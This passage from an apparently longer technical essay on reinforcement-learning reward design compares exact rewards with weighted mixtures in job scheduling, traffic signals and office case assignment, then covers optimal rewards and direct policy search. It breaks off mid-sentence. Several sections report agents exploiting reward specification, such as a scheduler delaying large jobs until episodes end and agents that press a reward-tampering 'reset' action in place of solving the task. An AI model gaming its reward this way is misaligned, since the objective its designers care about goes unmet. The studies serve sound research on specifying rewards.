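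If these episodes end at a predictable time, the agent can learn to put off certain large jobs until then. It receives no penalty for the time those jobs would still need, so this strategy is optimal over a fixed period. The fault is in how the reward is specified, and a better training algorithm would only find the strategy sooner. Mao and colleagues found that when jobs kept arriving after training, some waited indefinitely.

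Drawing the length of each episode from an exponential distribution removed the incentive to delay large jobs until the episode ended. This distribution is memoryless, so the chance of the episode ending in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. The agent can no longer tell when the end is near, and it is penalized for every large job it keeps waiting.

Ending episodes at random reintroduces a kind of discount. If episodes last m minutes on average, the probability that one is still running after t minutes is e^(−t/m), so the expected penalty for later waiting shrinks as it would under a discount. Mao and colleagues kept this effect small by raising the average episode length during training until an episode covered a few hundred job arrivals.

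Another of their experiments went wrong because the agent was trained on batches of jobs, which were a poor model of a continuous stream, although the reward was exact for the batches. Every job in a batch was present from the start, so the agent learned to leave the large jobs until last, which gives the lowest sum of completion times for a batch. When jobs arrived continuously, it kept putting off the large ones and, at high loads, never got to them. Above 65 per cent load, it did worse than the best hand-tuned rule.

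### Queue length and travel time

Traffic signal control is one setting for testing exact rewards against weighted mixtures of indicators. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* proposes a single-term reward in which the agent loses 1 point each second for every car queued at the junction.

The derivation follows N cars from the arrival of the first to the departure of the last, τ seconds later. Adding up the queue lengths over all the seconds counts each car once for every second it stands still. The result, W, is the total waiting time. Let l be the length of the road and μ the speed of a car that meets no obstruction, so that every car needs l/μ seconds for the drive itself. Then

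average travel time = W/N + l/μ = τq̄/N + l/μ

where q̄ is the average queue length. If 100 cars stand still for a total of 1,000 seconds, and each needs 27 seconds to drive 300 metres, the average travel time is 10 + 27 = 37 seconds.

The derivation assumes no discounting, a fixed set of cars, and the same unobstructed driving time under every policy. It also treats each car as either standing or driving at full speed, so a car that crawls through heavy traffic incurs no extra penalty.

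The second form of the equation also requires τ to be the same for every policy. Otherwise a controller could lower the average queue by taking longer to clear the junction. The first form does not have this requirement. Its undiscounted return is minus the sum W, so the reward remains exact even if τ varies.

The researchers tested the reward at a simulated junction with uniform traffic of 550 vehicles per lane per hour. The agent's inputs were always the number of vehicles in each lane and the current signal phase. They chose the weights of the mixtures by cross-validation, which means trying several and keeping those that worked best on separate data. The figures are average travel times in seconds:

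| Indicator used as the reward | On its own | Mixed with queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 31.66 | – |
| Number of vehicles | 33.21 | 33.46 |
| Average waiting time | 37.32 | 34.85 |
| Delay | 105.57 | 40.02 |

No mixture did as well as queue length alone. On the same kind of traffic, the controller also performed almost identically to a classical timing formula that is optimal under these idealised conditions, so a loss of either kind could only have been small.

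The result for the number of vehicles gives a scale for judging the other differences. This reward penalises every car on the approach, moving or not, so without a discount it adds up to the total travel time. By the reasoning that favours queue length, it should do at least as well as queue length, but it was 1.55 seconds worse. That gap must come from discounting, the end of the simulation or training. The gap between queue length alone and the mixture of waiting time and queue length was not much larger, with the mixture 3.19 seconds worse.

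The 74 seconds lost with the delay reward are a different case. A delay reward can also match the objective exactly if it adds up the time lost by all the cars, because that sum is their total travel time minus a constant. An average over cars or lanes does not match it exactly. If each lane counts equally, for example, a lane with one stationary car can matter as much as a lane with twenty.

### The Los Angeles comparison

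In a simulation of four successive junctions in Los Angeles, the average travel time was 126.63 seconds with the queue-length controller and 375.21 seconds with IntelliLight, an earlier deep reinforcement learning controller with several terms in its reward. In networks based on two Chinese cities, the queue-length controller's advantage was smaller, at 25 and 8 per cent.

IntelliLight also receives a more complicated description of the traffic, so these comparisons change more than the reward. In single-junction experiments with queue length as the reward, adding an image of the junction to the vehicle counts raised the average travel time from 31.66 to 38.27 seconds. Replacing the counts with average waiting times raised it to 59.92 seconds. An unknown part of the advantage in Los Angeles may therefore come from the simpler inputs.

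The derivation also covers only one junction. In the network, each controller's reward penalizes queues at its own junction, so the controller may shorten them by sending cars into a crowded road further on. Even without a discount, a single controller's reward does not equal the travel time across the network.

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, made a cleaner comparison by giving every agent the same inputs. They simulated a junction in Greater Manchester, trained ten agents with each reward and kept the best one. These are some of the average waiting times, in seconds:

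| Reward or rule | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Time spent standing | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Number of cars that cleared the junction | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first, without learning | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |

Agents trained on queue length did fairly well, but those trained on average speed did better at every level of demand. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that this is because the speed reward penalises slow-moving traffic and the queue reward does not. Agents trained on standing time did much worse in heavy traffic, even though the researchers judged the agents by standing time. The researchers suspect that this reward is harder to learn from because it depends on earlier moments as well as the current one.

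The discount may also have contributed. All the agents used a factor of 0.8 per decision, and each extension of a green light lasts 0.6 seconds. While a light stays green, waiting that occurs six seconds (ten decisions) later counts for about 11 per cent of its full weight. With such a steep discount, none of these rewards adds up to the total waiting time, so the experiment provides little evidence about exact rewards. It does suggest that a reward whose formula matches the objective can still give poor results when the training settings change what it adds up to.

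### Weighted rewards in 2026

Researchers still combine indicators in a single reward. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the agent for the queue length plus 0.2 times the accumulated waiting time on an artificial grid of 25 junctions, but only for the queue length on a road network from Monaco.

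The waiting term weighs long waits more heavily than short ones, so it does more than measure waiting a second time. The agents decide every five seconds. If a car stands for 60 seconds in an otherwise empty lane, its accumulated wait at successive decisions is 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60 seconds, which adds up to 390. Two such cars that stand for 30 seconds each add up to only 210, although the total waiting time is the same. Pei and colleagues intended this effect, as they included the term for fairness. They dropped it in Monaco because they expected the varied lengths and capacities of the roads to make it too erratic. The two rewards were used on different networks, so the results don't show which works better.

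Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, does test the terms separately. A PPO agent controls a simulated junction in Kuwait, with traffic based on real counts. It earns points for cars that pass and loses points for queue length and accumulated waiting time. Alsaqabi trained further agents without one or both of the penalties and measured the average delay per vehicle at three levels of demand:

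| Reward or controller | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Passing cars, queue length and waiting time | 27.81 |
| Passing cars and queue length | 30.67 |
| Passing cars and waiting time | 32.67 |
| Passing cars only | 76.61 |
| Rule that responds to queues | 41.88 |
| Fixed timing | 49.11 |

The poor result from rewarding only passing cars resembles the problem with giving 1 point per finished case. In the main experiment, Alsaqabi's three controllers each let through about 36,225 vehicles in a day, and their totals differed by fewer than five. An undiscounted count of passing cars would therefore be nearly the same for all three, despite large differences in delay.

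In the second row, removing the waiting penalty raised the delay by 10.3 per cent, which appears to contradict the 2019 experiment, where adding waiting time to queue length made travel times longer. But none of Alsaqabi's agents learned from queue length alone. The reported spread is across five evaluation seeds, which vary the simulated traffic, so it does not show how much the delay would vary between agents trained with the same reward.

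The queue term also differs from the running penalty in the derivation. Alsaqabi's reward penalizes the agent for the queue once per decision, and each decision sets a green phase of 15 to 60 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow. If ten cars were always waiting, an agent that chose the shortest phases would be penalized for them 200 times an hour, and one that chose the longest about 57 times, even though the drivers would wait equally long in both cases. The penalty for accumulated waiting may help offset this bias towards long phases. To find out, a researcher could multiply the queue by the time elapsed, train several agents on that term alone, and compare them with agents trained on the full mixture.

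## Why an exact reward can still produce a poor policy

The running charge for cases in the office adds up to the sum of the cycle times, so the policy with the highest return is also the best policy for the objective. Middelhuis and colleagues trained PPO agents with this charge in their six small offices, and only the agent in the N-network matched the best policy. These are the optimality gaps, in per cent:

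| Process | PPO with the exact reward | PPO with 1/(1 + CT) | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| High utilisation | 3,801 | 10 | 101 |
| Slow server | 6,083 | 2 | 95 |
| Slow downstream | 2,422 | 0 | 15 |
| N-network | 1 | 34,440 | 12 |
| Parallel | 41 | 15 | 16 |

Because the specification gap is zero, each of these losses is entirely a learning gap. In the slow server process, the mean cycle time is about 723 time units instead of 11.7. The exact reward led to worse results than random assignment in four processes and worse results than 1/(1 + CT) in five, although 1/(1 + CT) misrepresents the objective.

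### Penalties and long episodes

Middelhuis and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good actions are hard to identify because the agent receives only penalties. But PPO compares each outcome with the value function's prediction. If the prediction is −100 and the outcome is −90, the action becomes more likely. Negative rewards should therefore cause trouble mainly at the start, before the value function has learned to predict the size of the penalties. The agent in the N-network also received only penalties but still reached the optimum.

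The other explanation is that returns depend on how much of the episode is left. In the high-utilisation process, even the best policy collects a total penalty of about 45,000 points (2,500 cases at 18 each). An action at the start has a return of about −45,000, while the same action in the same situation halfway through has one of about −22,500. The agent's inputs do not include the time or the number of cases left, so the value function makes the same prediction for both. If it predicts the average, early actions look very bad and late ones very good, regardless of their merits. A good assignment may save only a few dozen points, which is easy to miss among errors of this size.

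Many versions of PPO reduce the problem by replacing part of the return with the value function's prediction for a later state, but how much this helps depends on the prediction's accuracy. A discount factor of 0.999 would also help by putting most of the weight on the next thousand decisions, but the reward would no longer be exact.

Episode length is the more convincing explanation, but it doesn't account for the agent's success in the N-network, where episodes also contain 2,500 cases. The agent did well in the two processes with the shortest optimal cycle times, 5.7 and 5.8, and poorly in the other four, whose optimal cycle times range from 9.7 to 18.0. Busier processes take longer to recover from a mistake, which may make learning harder, though six processes are too few to establish this.

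The agent also cannot observe the full size of a large backlog. Its input for each queue stops rising at 100 cases, so a queue of 101 looks the same as a queue of 1,000. With a mean cycle time of 723 time units and a new case every two, the office holds hundreds of cases. If the agent begins to clear such a backlog, its input for a queue does not change until that queue falls below 100.

The training settings may also have contributed to the poor policy, since all except the discount factor were again carried over from 1/(1 + CT). The exact reward produces returns in the tens of thousands, and such large values can be hard for a value network to learn. Dividing every reward by a constant would keep the reward exact and might make it easier to learn from.

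### How Decima learned from the same reward

The reward for Decima, the cluster scheduler that Mao and colleagues trained, was also minus the number of jobs present multiplied by the time elapsed. Decima therefore received only penalties, yet it beat the best hand-tuned rules.

Decima learns by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. For each decision in an episode, the algorithm adds up all the rewards that follow and subtracts a baseline, the total reward expected from that point on. It then makes the decision more likely if the total was above the baseline. A simple baseline for the tenth decision is the average total reward that followed the tenth decision in other episodes. Because this baseline changes as the episode goes on, it largely removes the effect of episode length that may have hindered the office agent's learning.

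The arrivals remain a source of noise, because a burst of large jobs after a good decision still leads to heavy penalties. Mao and colleagues therefore replay the same sequence of arrivals in several episodes and average only over those episodes. They can do this because they train the agent in a simulator and its decisions don't affect when jobs arrive.

Suppose a good decision saves 4 points compared with a poor one, and arrivals are equally likely to be quiet or busy:

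| Arrivals | Decision | Return | Compared with the overall average of −112 | Compared with the average for the same arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Good | −20 | +92 | +2 |
| Quiet | Poor | −24 | +88 | −2 |
| Busy | Good | −200 | −88 | +2 |
| Busy | Poor | −204 | −92 | −2 |

With the overall average as the baseline, a poor decision in a quiet period looks far better than a good one in a busy period. The good decision averages +2 and the poor one −2, but random arrivals shift each result by about 90 points. The algorithm would need about 2,000 samples of a decision to reduce the random error in its average to 2 points. With separate baselines for quiet and busy periods, each sample correctly shows whether the decision was good or poor.

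Later decisions and task durations also vary in real episodes, but at loads above 75 per cent, the separate baselines cut Decima's average job completion time by about half. Without them, Decima did worse than the tuned rule at high load, although it was trained on the same reward function.

Decima also trained on episodes that gradually lengthened, which kept it from wasting time on early backlogs. The office agents worked through all 2,500 cases from the first episode, so agents with a poor early policy would have spent most of their training in an overcrowded office. Mao and colleagues did not measure the effect of lengthening episodes separately from Decima's other training aids.

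Decima's success shows that an agent can learn well from penalties alone. The baselines and growing episodes that helped Decima may not be enough for the office agents, though, because Decima also differs from them in its algorithm, its network and the information it receives. A direct test would add these two aids to the office agents' training one at a time.

### Finding out which actions are good

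Besides variance, another obstacle to learning is credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions caused which rewards. A dense reward, one given at every step, doesn't solve this problem. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak et al., 2023) points out that a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense but doesn't indicate how to reach the goal.

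The running charge has a similar weakness. When the clerk has a 2-hour case and a 6-hour case, the agent loses 2 points per hour for the first two hours whichever case comes first, so the benefit of starting with the short case appears only from the third hour. The charge at each step also depends on chance, because a decision made just before a new case arrives covers a shorter period and so brings a smaller charge.

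The agent also has to try good actions often enough to discover that they are good. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the agent seems not to have done so. The agent controls a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves candidate solutions by mutating and recombining them. The algorithm has to find a hidden string of bits with as few evaluations of candidates as possible. At each step, the agent chooses a number λ from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the algorithm evaluates about 2λ candidates.

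The reward is the number of newly correct bits minus the number of evaluations. In any run that finds the string, the agent can't affect the total gain in correct bits, so maximizing the total reward without a discount is the same as minimizing evaluations, which is the objective. Earlier theoretical work gives a formula for a good policy, which starts with a small λ and raises it as fewer bits remain wrong. The trained agents instead tended to get stuck on λ = 1 throughout the run, the choice that uses the fewest evaluations at each step.

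Making half of the agent's actions random instead of a fifth did not solve the problem. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step worked much better. For strings of 300 bits, the best policies found in ten training runs needed these numbers of evaluations on average:

| Reward or policy | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 2,500 |
| Original reward plus 5 per step | 2,564 |
| Original reward minus 5 per step | 1,835 |
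| Formula from theory | 1,883 |
| Best known policy | 1,725 |

More negative rewards helped, contrary to what the first explanation for the office agents would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues used a double deep Q-network, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Its estimates start near zero, so when rewards are strongly negative, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, and it switches to those. PPO doesn't choose actions this way, so the result is only indirect evidence about the office agents.

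The constant may also have worked by changing which policy has the highest return. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99. If each step uses 2 evaluations, the discounted penalty for even an endless run is only 200 points, so the agents have little reason to finish quickly. Subtracting another 5 per step raises this penalty to 700 and favours a larger λ, which needs fewer steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, supports this reading because removing the discount also led to successful learning with the Q-network.

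The later study also tested PPO. With the original reward and strings of 300 bits, PPO's best policies needed 35 per cent more evaluations than the theoretical formula restricted to the same values of λ. Removing the discount did not solve the problem, because it made PPO's learning signal too noisy. An automated search for better training settings made learning more stable but found no effective policy. Better settings alone might therefore not have been enough for the office agents either, although the tasks are quite different.

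### What the agent cannot observe

Even a perfectly trained agent can't respond to a difference it can't observe. In the parallel process, an exact reward penalizes the agent for delays to half-finished cases, but the agent can't see which cases are half-finished. The optimality gap of 41 per cent doesn't include the resulting loss, because the benchmark policy lacks this information too.

An experiment with Decima shows how much a single extra input can matter. Mao and colleagues tested it on jobs arriving every 45 seconds on average, after training it with different arrival rates:

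| Scheduler | Average job completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Decima trained at the same arrival rate | 65.4 |
| Decima trained on a mixture of rates and told the current rate | 76.6 |
| Decima trained on a mixture of rates | 82.3 |
| Best hand-tuned rule | 91.2 |
| Decima trained on jobs arriving every 75 seconds | 104.8 |

All four versions of Decima, a learned job scheduler, were trained with the same reward. The version trained on slower job arrivals than it faced in testing performed worse than the hand-tuned rule. Training on a mixture of arrival rates recovered part of the lost performance, and also giving Decima the current rate recovered a little more, though results varied widely between tests.

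### When a different reward works better

If training is imperfect, the reward that matches the objective is not always the best one to train on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this the basis of what later work calls the optimal reward problem. Take a particular agent, a set of environments and a set of possible rewards. Let h(r) be everything that happens while the agent learns and acts with reward r, and let F measure how well that history meets the objective. The optimal reward is

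r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h(r))

Under this definition, a reward's quality depends on what the agent actually does with it, including any mistakes the agent makes. A designer should therefore minimise the sum of the specification gap and the learning gap, but an exact reward removes only the specification gap. If the set of possible rewards includes the exact one, the optimal reward is at least as good as the exact one and may be better.

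Suppose the agent in the clerk's office receives the exact reward but plans only 2 hours ahead. Both orders lose 4 points over those 2 hours, so the agent chooses at random, and the expected mean cycle time is 6 hours. If it also receives a 1-point bonus for choosing the shorter of two waiting cases, it always starts with the short case, and the mean falls to 5 hours. An agent that plans 3 hours ahead doesn't need the bonus, because over 3 hours it loses 5 points if it starts with the short case and 6 if it starts with the long one.

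The same bonus could be harmful in other environments, such as the slow server process, where always starting the task with the shortest expected duration is a bad policy. The best reward therefore depends on both the environment and the agent's limitations.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards in a simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. The objective was to be hungry for as few time steps as possible. Drinking did not count towards it, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward that outperformed the best reward based on hunger alone included a small penalty for being thirsty. A penalty of about 0.04 worked best, while some other rewards made the agent focus so much on avoiding thirst that it ate too little. Rewarding a means to the objective, such as avoiding thirst, can therefore help a slow learner, but only if the reward is about the right size.

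Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the agent's limitations directly in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A simulated bird searches for worms at the ends of three corridors, and a worm can be up to eight steps away. The objective is the number of worms eaten. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current situation, which encourages it to search systematically.

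When the bird planned zero steps ahead, it acted at random, so no reward could help. When it planned eight or more steps ahead, a reward for eating was optimal. At depths between these, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general and that an agent without limitations never needs a reward other than the objective.

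In another experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but could not see a worm until it reached it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating | 0.009 |
| Acting at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Able to remember which places it has searched | 115.3 |

The bird that received the objective as its reward did far worse than one acting at random. With the bonus, it did better than random, because the bonus depends on the bird's past actions and so partly replaces the memory it lacks. Giving the bird a real memory worked even better.

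This is a strong argument for engineered rewards, and the results from the six offices fit it. For PPO with the settings Middelhuis and colleagues used, 1/(1 + CT) was a better reward than the exact one in five processes. But the N-network shows the risk of choosing a reward without checking it in each environment. Singh and Sorg found their rewards by running many agents and measuring the objective each time. Their results support rewards tested this way much more than formulas that merely look sensible. A reward that suits a limited agent may also need replacing when a better algorithm or a larger network removes the limitation.

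### Adjusting the reward during training

Testing thousands of rewards is expensive. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, therefore developed a method that adjusts the reward gradually while the agent is running. Gupta and colleagues take a similar approach with two levels of optimisation. The designer supplies a primary reward, which represents the objective, and an auxiliary reward, which may be a poor guide. Their method combines them as

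r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × primary reward + φ₃(s) × auxiliary reward

where s is the state, a is the action and the φ terms are adjustable. The inner level trains a policy on the combined reward. The outer level measures that policy by the primary reward alone and changes the φ terms to improve the result. To do so, it estimates how a small change in the reward would alter the trained policy, and how that would alter the primary return. If the auxiliary reward leads the agent astray, the outer level can reduce its weight to zero or make it negative. The method also favours combinations that work with a low discount factor, since these give the agent useful feedback sooner.

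Gupta and colleagues tested the method on standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. One auxiliary reward favoured the actions of a good policy, and another favoured those of a bad one:

| How the rewards are combined | Steps with the good guide | Steps with the bad guide |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by the two-level method | 487 | 476 |
| Added together | 499 | 9 |
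| Auxiliary reward used as a potential | 9 | 500 |

The two-level method performed slightly worse with the good guide but avoided a severe failure with the bad one. The last row is not a fair test of potential-based shaping, because both guides depend on the action and the usual guarantee covers only potentials that depend solely on the state. Gupta and colleagues identify a limitation that also applies to ordinary shaping, which leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. Even a shaping bonus that preserves the ranking of policies may therefore slow learning.

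The outer level still needs a reliable measurement of the objective, and the method assumes that the inner level settles on a stable policy. PPO's results in the busy offices suggest that it may not always do so.

### When the best policy is hard to learn

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a failure in which the reward favours solving the task but the agent doesn't learn to do so. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which it receives up to 1 point. It also has three "needs" that grow over time, which it can reduce by seeing new parts of the room, picking up objects and opening doors. The squares of these needs sum to 0.75 at the start, and the agent receives a reward whenever this sum falls.

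Like potential-based shaping, this extra reward telescopes. Over an episode it equals the sum at the start minus the sum at the end, so the agent cannot earn more than 0.75 from it. Metoyer then added an action that resets all the needs to zero. This is a form of tampering, but the limit of 0.75 still applies however often the agent takes that action.

PPO learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none. Reaching the goal would still have earned more reward. Metoyer checked 200 room layouts and found that on each one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 points by using the reset once or twice and then reaching the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, and the trained agents earned about 0.7.

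Those calculations assume that the agent can see the whole room, whereas the PPO agents saw only part of it. But the agents without the reset action had the same limited view and usually succeeded, so the view alone can't explain the failure.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts almost at random presses the reset about once in seven steps, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75. After that, frequent small rewards for well-timed resets may make the rare reward for reaching the goal hard to learn from. The trained agents' choices did remain close to random. Apart from a few variations, all runs used one set of PPO settings, and Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, so other settings might have avoided the failure.

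The same extra reward could help or hinder learning. In one experiment with 20 runs per condition, PPO succeeded in 11 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with the needs added, and in only 1 when the reset action was also available. With a penalty of 0.01 points per reset, it still succeeded in only 3 runs, but with a penalty of 0.1 it succeeded in all 20. Solving the task was the best policy even without a penalty.

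## Searching for a policy by the objective itself

Researchers describe two methods as optimising the objective directly. The first trains an agent on an exact reward. The agent still receives a number after every decision and has to work out from those numbers which decisions were good. The second, direct search, uses no per-decision rewards. A program runs a policy, measures the objective over the whole run, and keeps the policy if it beats the previous best. For the clerk with a 2-hour case and a 6-hour case, direct search would try both orders, record mean cycle times of 5 and 7 hours, and keep the order that gave 5.

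Neither method has a specification gap, but an agent with an exact reward may still fail to connect a penalty with the decision that caused it, as PPO apparently did in the busier offices. A direct search avoids this problem, but it gets only one number from each run, so it needs a great many runs or a policy with few parameters.

### Comparing actions by simulation

The algorithm that Middelhuis and colleagues introduced in 2025 uses both ideas. It starts with a greedy policy and repeats the following steps ten times:

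1. Generate 5,000 random states of the simulated office.
2. In each state, try every possible action. Take the action, follow the current policy for the next 99 decisions, and add up the running charge for the cases in the office. Do this 100 times per action and take the average.
3. Label the state with the action that had the lowest average charge.
4. Train a neural network to predict the label from the agent's usual inputs.
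5. Run the new policy for 300 full episodes. Keep it if it does better than the old policy, and otherwise go back to the old one.

Each simulated run in step 2 is a rollout. The algorithm uses the exact reward to pick the best action in each state, then uses the objective itself, the result over whole episodes, to decide whether to keep the new policy.

PPO had learned badly from the same running penalty, probably in part because its returns depend on how much of the episode is left. Rollouts avoid this because they always cover 100 decisions. The rollout-based algorithm also compares each action only with the alternatives in the same state. If 50 cases are waiting, every action leads to a large penalty, but only the differences between the penalties affect the label. The network only has to pick the best action and doesn't have to predict a return.

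Those differences can be small compared with the effects of chance, so the algorithm simulates all the actions in a state with the same random numbers. A burst of arrivals then affects every action alike. Decima's training similarly replayed the same arrivals in several episodes. Suppose the returns of two actions each have a standard deviation of 90 points. With separate random numbers, the average difference over 100 rollouts of each action has a standard error of 12.7 points. If sharing the random numbers gives the two returns a correlation of 0.99, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

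A rollout of 100 decisions does not match the objective perfectly. It ignores any consequences that appear later. Two rollouts may also cover different lengths of time, and the shorter one collects a smaller penalty even if it serves nobody faster. Middelhuis and colleagues therefore also trained the algorithm on a version of each process with equal time steps. These are the optimality gaps, in per cent:

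| Process | Rollout algorithm | Rollout algorithm, equal time steps | Shortest expected task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 0.53 | 1.24 | 4.07 |
| High utilisation | 3.78 | 0.89 | 9.12 |
| Slow server | 2.56 | 1.29 | 151.07 |
| Slow downstream | −0.30 | 1.00 | 46.76 |
| N-network | 0.17 | 1.55 | 23.79 |
| Parallel | 1.13 | 1.55 | 44.02 |

On the original processes, the gaps ranged from −0.30 to 3.78 per cent, and none was statistically significant. Equal time steps made no significant difference either. But the test could easily miss a loss of 2 or 3 per cent in the high-utilisation process, where the best policy's mean of 18.0 time units has a margin of error of 0.55, or 3 per cent. Any such loss would still be far smaller than PPO's under the same reward.

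### The limits of the comparison

The researchers could calculate these gaps only because the processes are so small. Their method, value iteration, needs equal time steps, but events in an office happen at irregular intervals. They therefore divided time into steps half as long as the shortest average interval between events, so many steps contain no event. They also capped each queue at 100 cases, but no queue exceeded that number even under random assignment, so the cap is unlikely to have changed the best policy.

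A process with two queues of 0 to 100 cases and two employees, each idle or busy with one of two activities, has at most about 92,000 states. The number soon becomes unmanageable in larger processes. The rollout algorithm could still run there because it doesn't need to know the best policy, but nobody could check how close its policy came to the best one. Middelhuis and colleagues leave larger processes to future work.

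The amount of simulation is also large. If a state offers three actions on average, one iteration takes 5,000 × 3 × 100 × 100 = 150 million simulated decisions, and ten iterations take 1.5 billion. The PPO agents in the 2023 study were limited to 20 million, so the comparison does not give both algorithms the same amount of simulation. More simulation alone might not have helped the PPO agents, though, since their policies stopped changing well before the limit. In the largest processes of that study, the agent chooses among up to 24 actions, which could raise the number of simulated decisions per iteration to 1.2 billion.

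### A scoring rule with seven weights

The 2023 study had already included a purer form of direct search. Middelhuis and colleagues gave every possible assignment of an employee to a task a score:

score = w₁ × mean duration + w₂ × variance of the duration + w₃ × rank of the task + w₄ × rank of the employee − w₅ × probability of finishing the case − w₆ × queue length

The ranks show how quick the task is compared with the employee's other options, and how quick the employee is compared with others who are free. The policy makes the assignment with the lowest score. If no score is below a seventh weight, w₇, it postpones.

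Suppose w₁ is 1, w₇ is 5 and the other weights are zero. The clerk's two cases then score 2 and 6, so the clerk does the short case and never starts the long one. A search that measures cycle time would reject these weights, because the average includes unfinished cases.

To find good weights, they used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict which weights are worth trying next. It tried up to 20 sets of weights for each process and measured the mean cycle time of each set over 5,000 simulations. The agent in the table below is the PPO agent that learned from 1/(1 + CT), and the figures are mean cycle times:

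| Process | Scoring rule | PPO agent | First-in-first-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| High utilisation | 19.4 | 17.9 | 26.5 |
| Slow server | 14.7 | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| Slow downstream | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| N-network | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Parallel | 12.6 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

In the N-network, the PPO agent had neglected special requests until the researchers penalised postponing. The scoring rule needed no such penalty, because the search minimised the mean cycle time directly, and neglecting half the cases raises it. However, first-in-first-out did just as well without any tuning.

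The slow server process gave the opposite result. The search used the true objective and still did much worse than an agent that had learned from an approximation. The loss has two possible sources:

J(best) − J(found) = [J(best) − J(best scoring rule)] + [J(best scoring rule) − J(found)]

The left-hand bracket is the loss from considering only policies that fit the formula, and the right-hand bracket is the loss from failing to find the best weights.

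The formula may not be at fault, because it can express a sensible rule for this process. With w₁ and w₆ at 1 and w₇ at 5, a task that takes an employee 10 time units on average scores 10 minus the queue length. The employee therefore starts it only when more than five cases are waiting, and otherwise leaves it for someone faster. Twenty trials are very few for seven weights, since testing every combination of just two values per weight would take 128.

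The slow downstream process is stronger evidence that the search can fail. The best policy there is to finish a case whenever possible, which the formula can express with a large w₅. With steady arrivals, the search found weights that did almost as well as first-in-first-out, which follows the same policy. With fluctuating arrivals, it ended with a mean cycle time of 37.5, compared with 28.4 for first-in-first-out, so it almost certainly missed a much better set of weights.

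The formula itself probably mattered more when the researchers linked all six processes, where the PPO agent beat the scoring rule in all three arrangements. Middelhuis and colleagues suggest that different parts of a large process need different weights. Choosing the shortest task works well in the low-utilisation process, where it gives a mean cycle time of 5.9, but badly in the slow downstream process, where it gives 14.9 instead of about 10. The scoring rule has to use the same w₁ in both. Separate weights for each part would avoid this conflict, but the search would then have to tune 42 numbers.

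Measuring the right objective therefore guarantees only that the search selects the better policies among those it tries. A small class of policies is easy to search but may not contain a good one. A neural network can represent far more policies, but the search then has to set thousands of parameters.

### Gradients through a simulator

A direct search can set thousands of parameters efficiently if the direction to change each one is known. Ordinary trial and error gives only a score, but in some problems calculus can give these directions.

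Suppose a shop starts each day with the same stock. A leftover item costs 1 to store, and a missed sale costs 4. On three past days, customers wanted 3, 7 and 5 items. With a stock of 6, the shop's costs would have been 3, 4 and 1, or 2.67 a day on average. One more item would have added 1 to the cost on the first and third days and saved 4 on the second. The slope of the average cost is (1 − 4 + 1)/3 = −0.67, so the shop should hold more stock. At 7 items the average cost is 2, and each item beyond that adds 1 a day.

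The shop can work this out from its records without trying random stock levels on its customers. In a realistic problem, leftover items remain for the next day and orders take weeks to arrive, so today's order affects costs long afterwards. Neural network software can calculate these effects automatically by applying the chain rule through the simulation.

*Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) lists three conditions for this method. The designer must know how orders and sales change the stock and what everything costs. The designer must also have records of outside events, such as demand, and the orders must not influence those events. Total cost must change smoothly with order size, apart from occasional kinks like the one at 7 items. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*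 (2025) applies the method to five classical types of problem, including perishable goods and a choice between two suppliers.

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE don't need these conditions, but they rely on random actions, and their estimates can be extremely noisy when episodes are long. With gradients from the simulator, the policy can be deterministic, so training uses the same policy as the finished system. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) lists this as an advantage, along with less noisy gradients when costs arrive late.

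Alvo and colleagues tested their method on inventory problems for which earlier research had found the lowest possible cost or a limit close to it:

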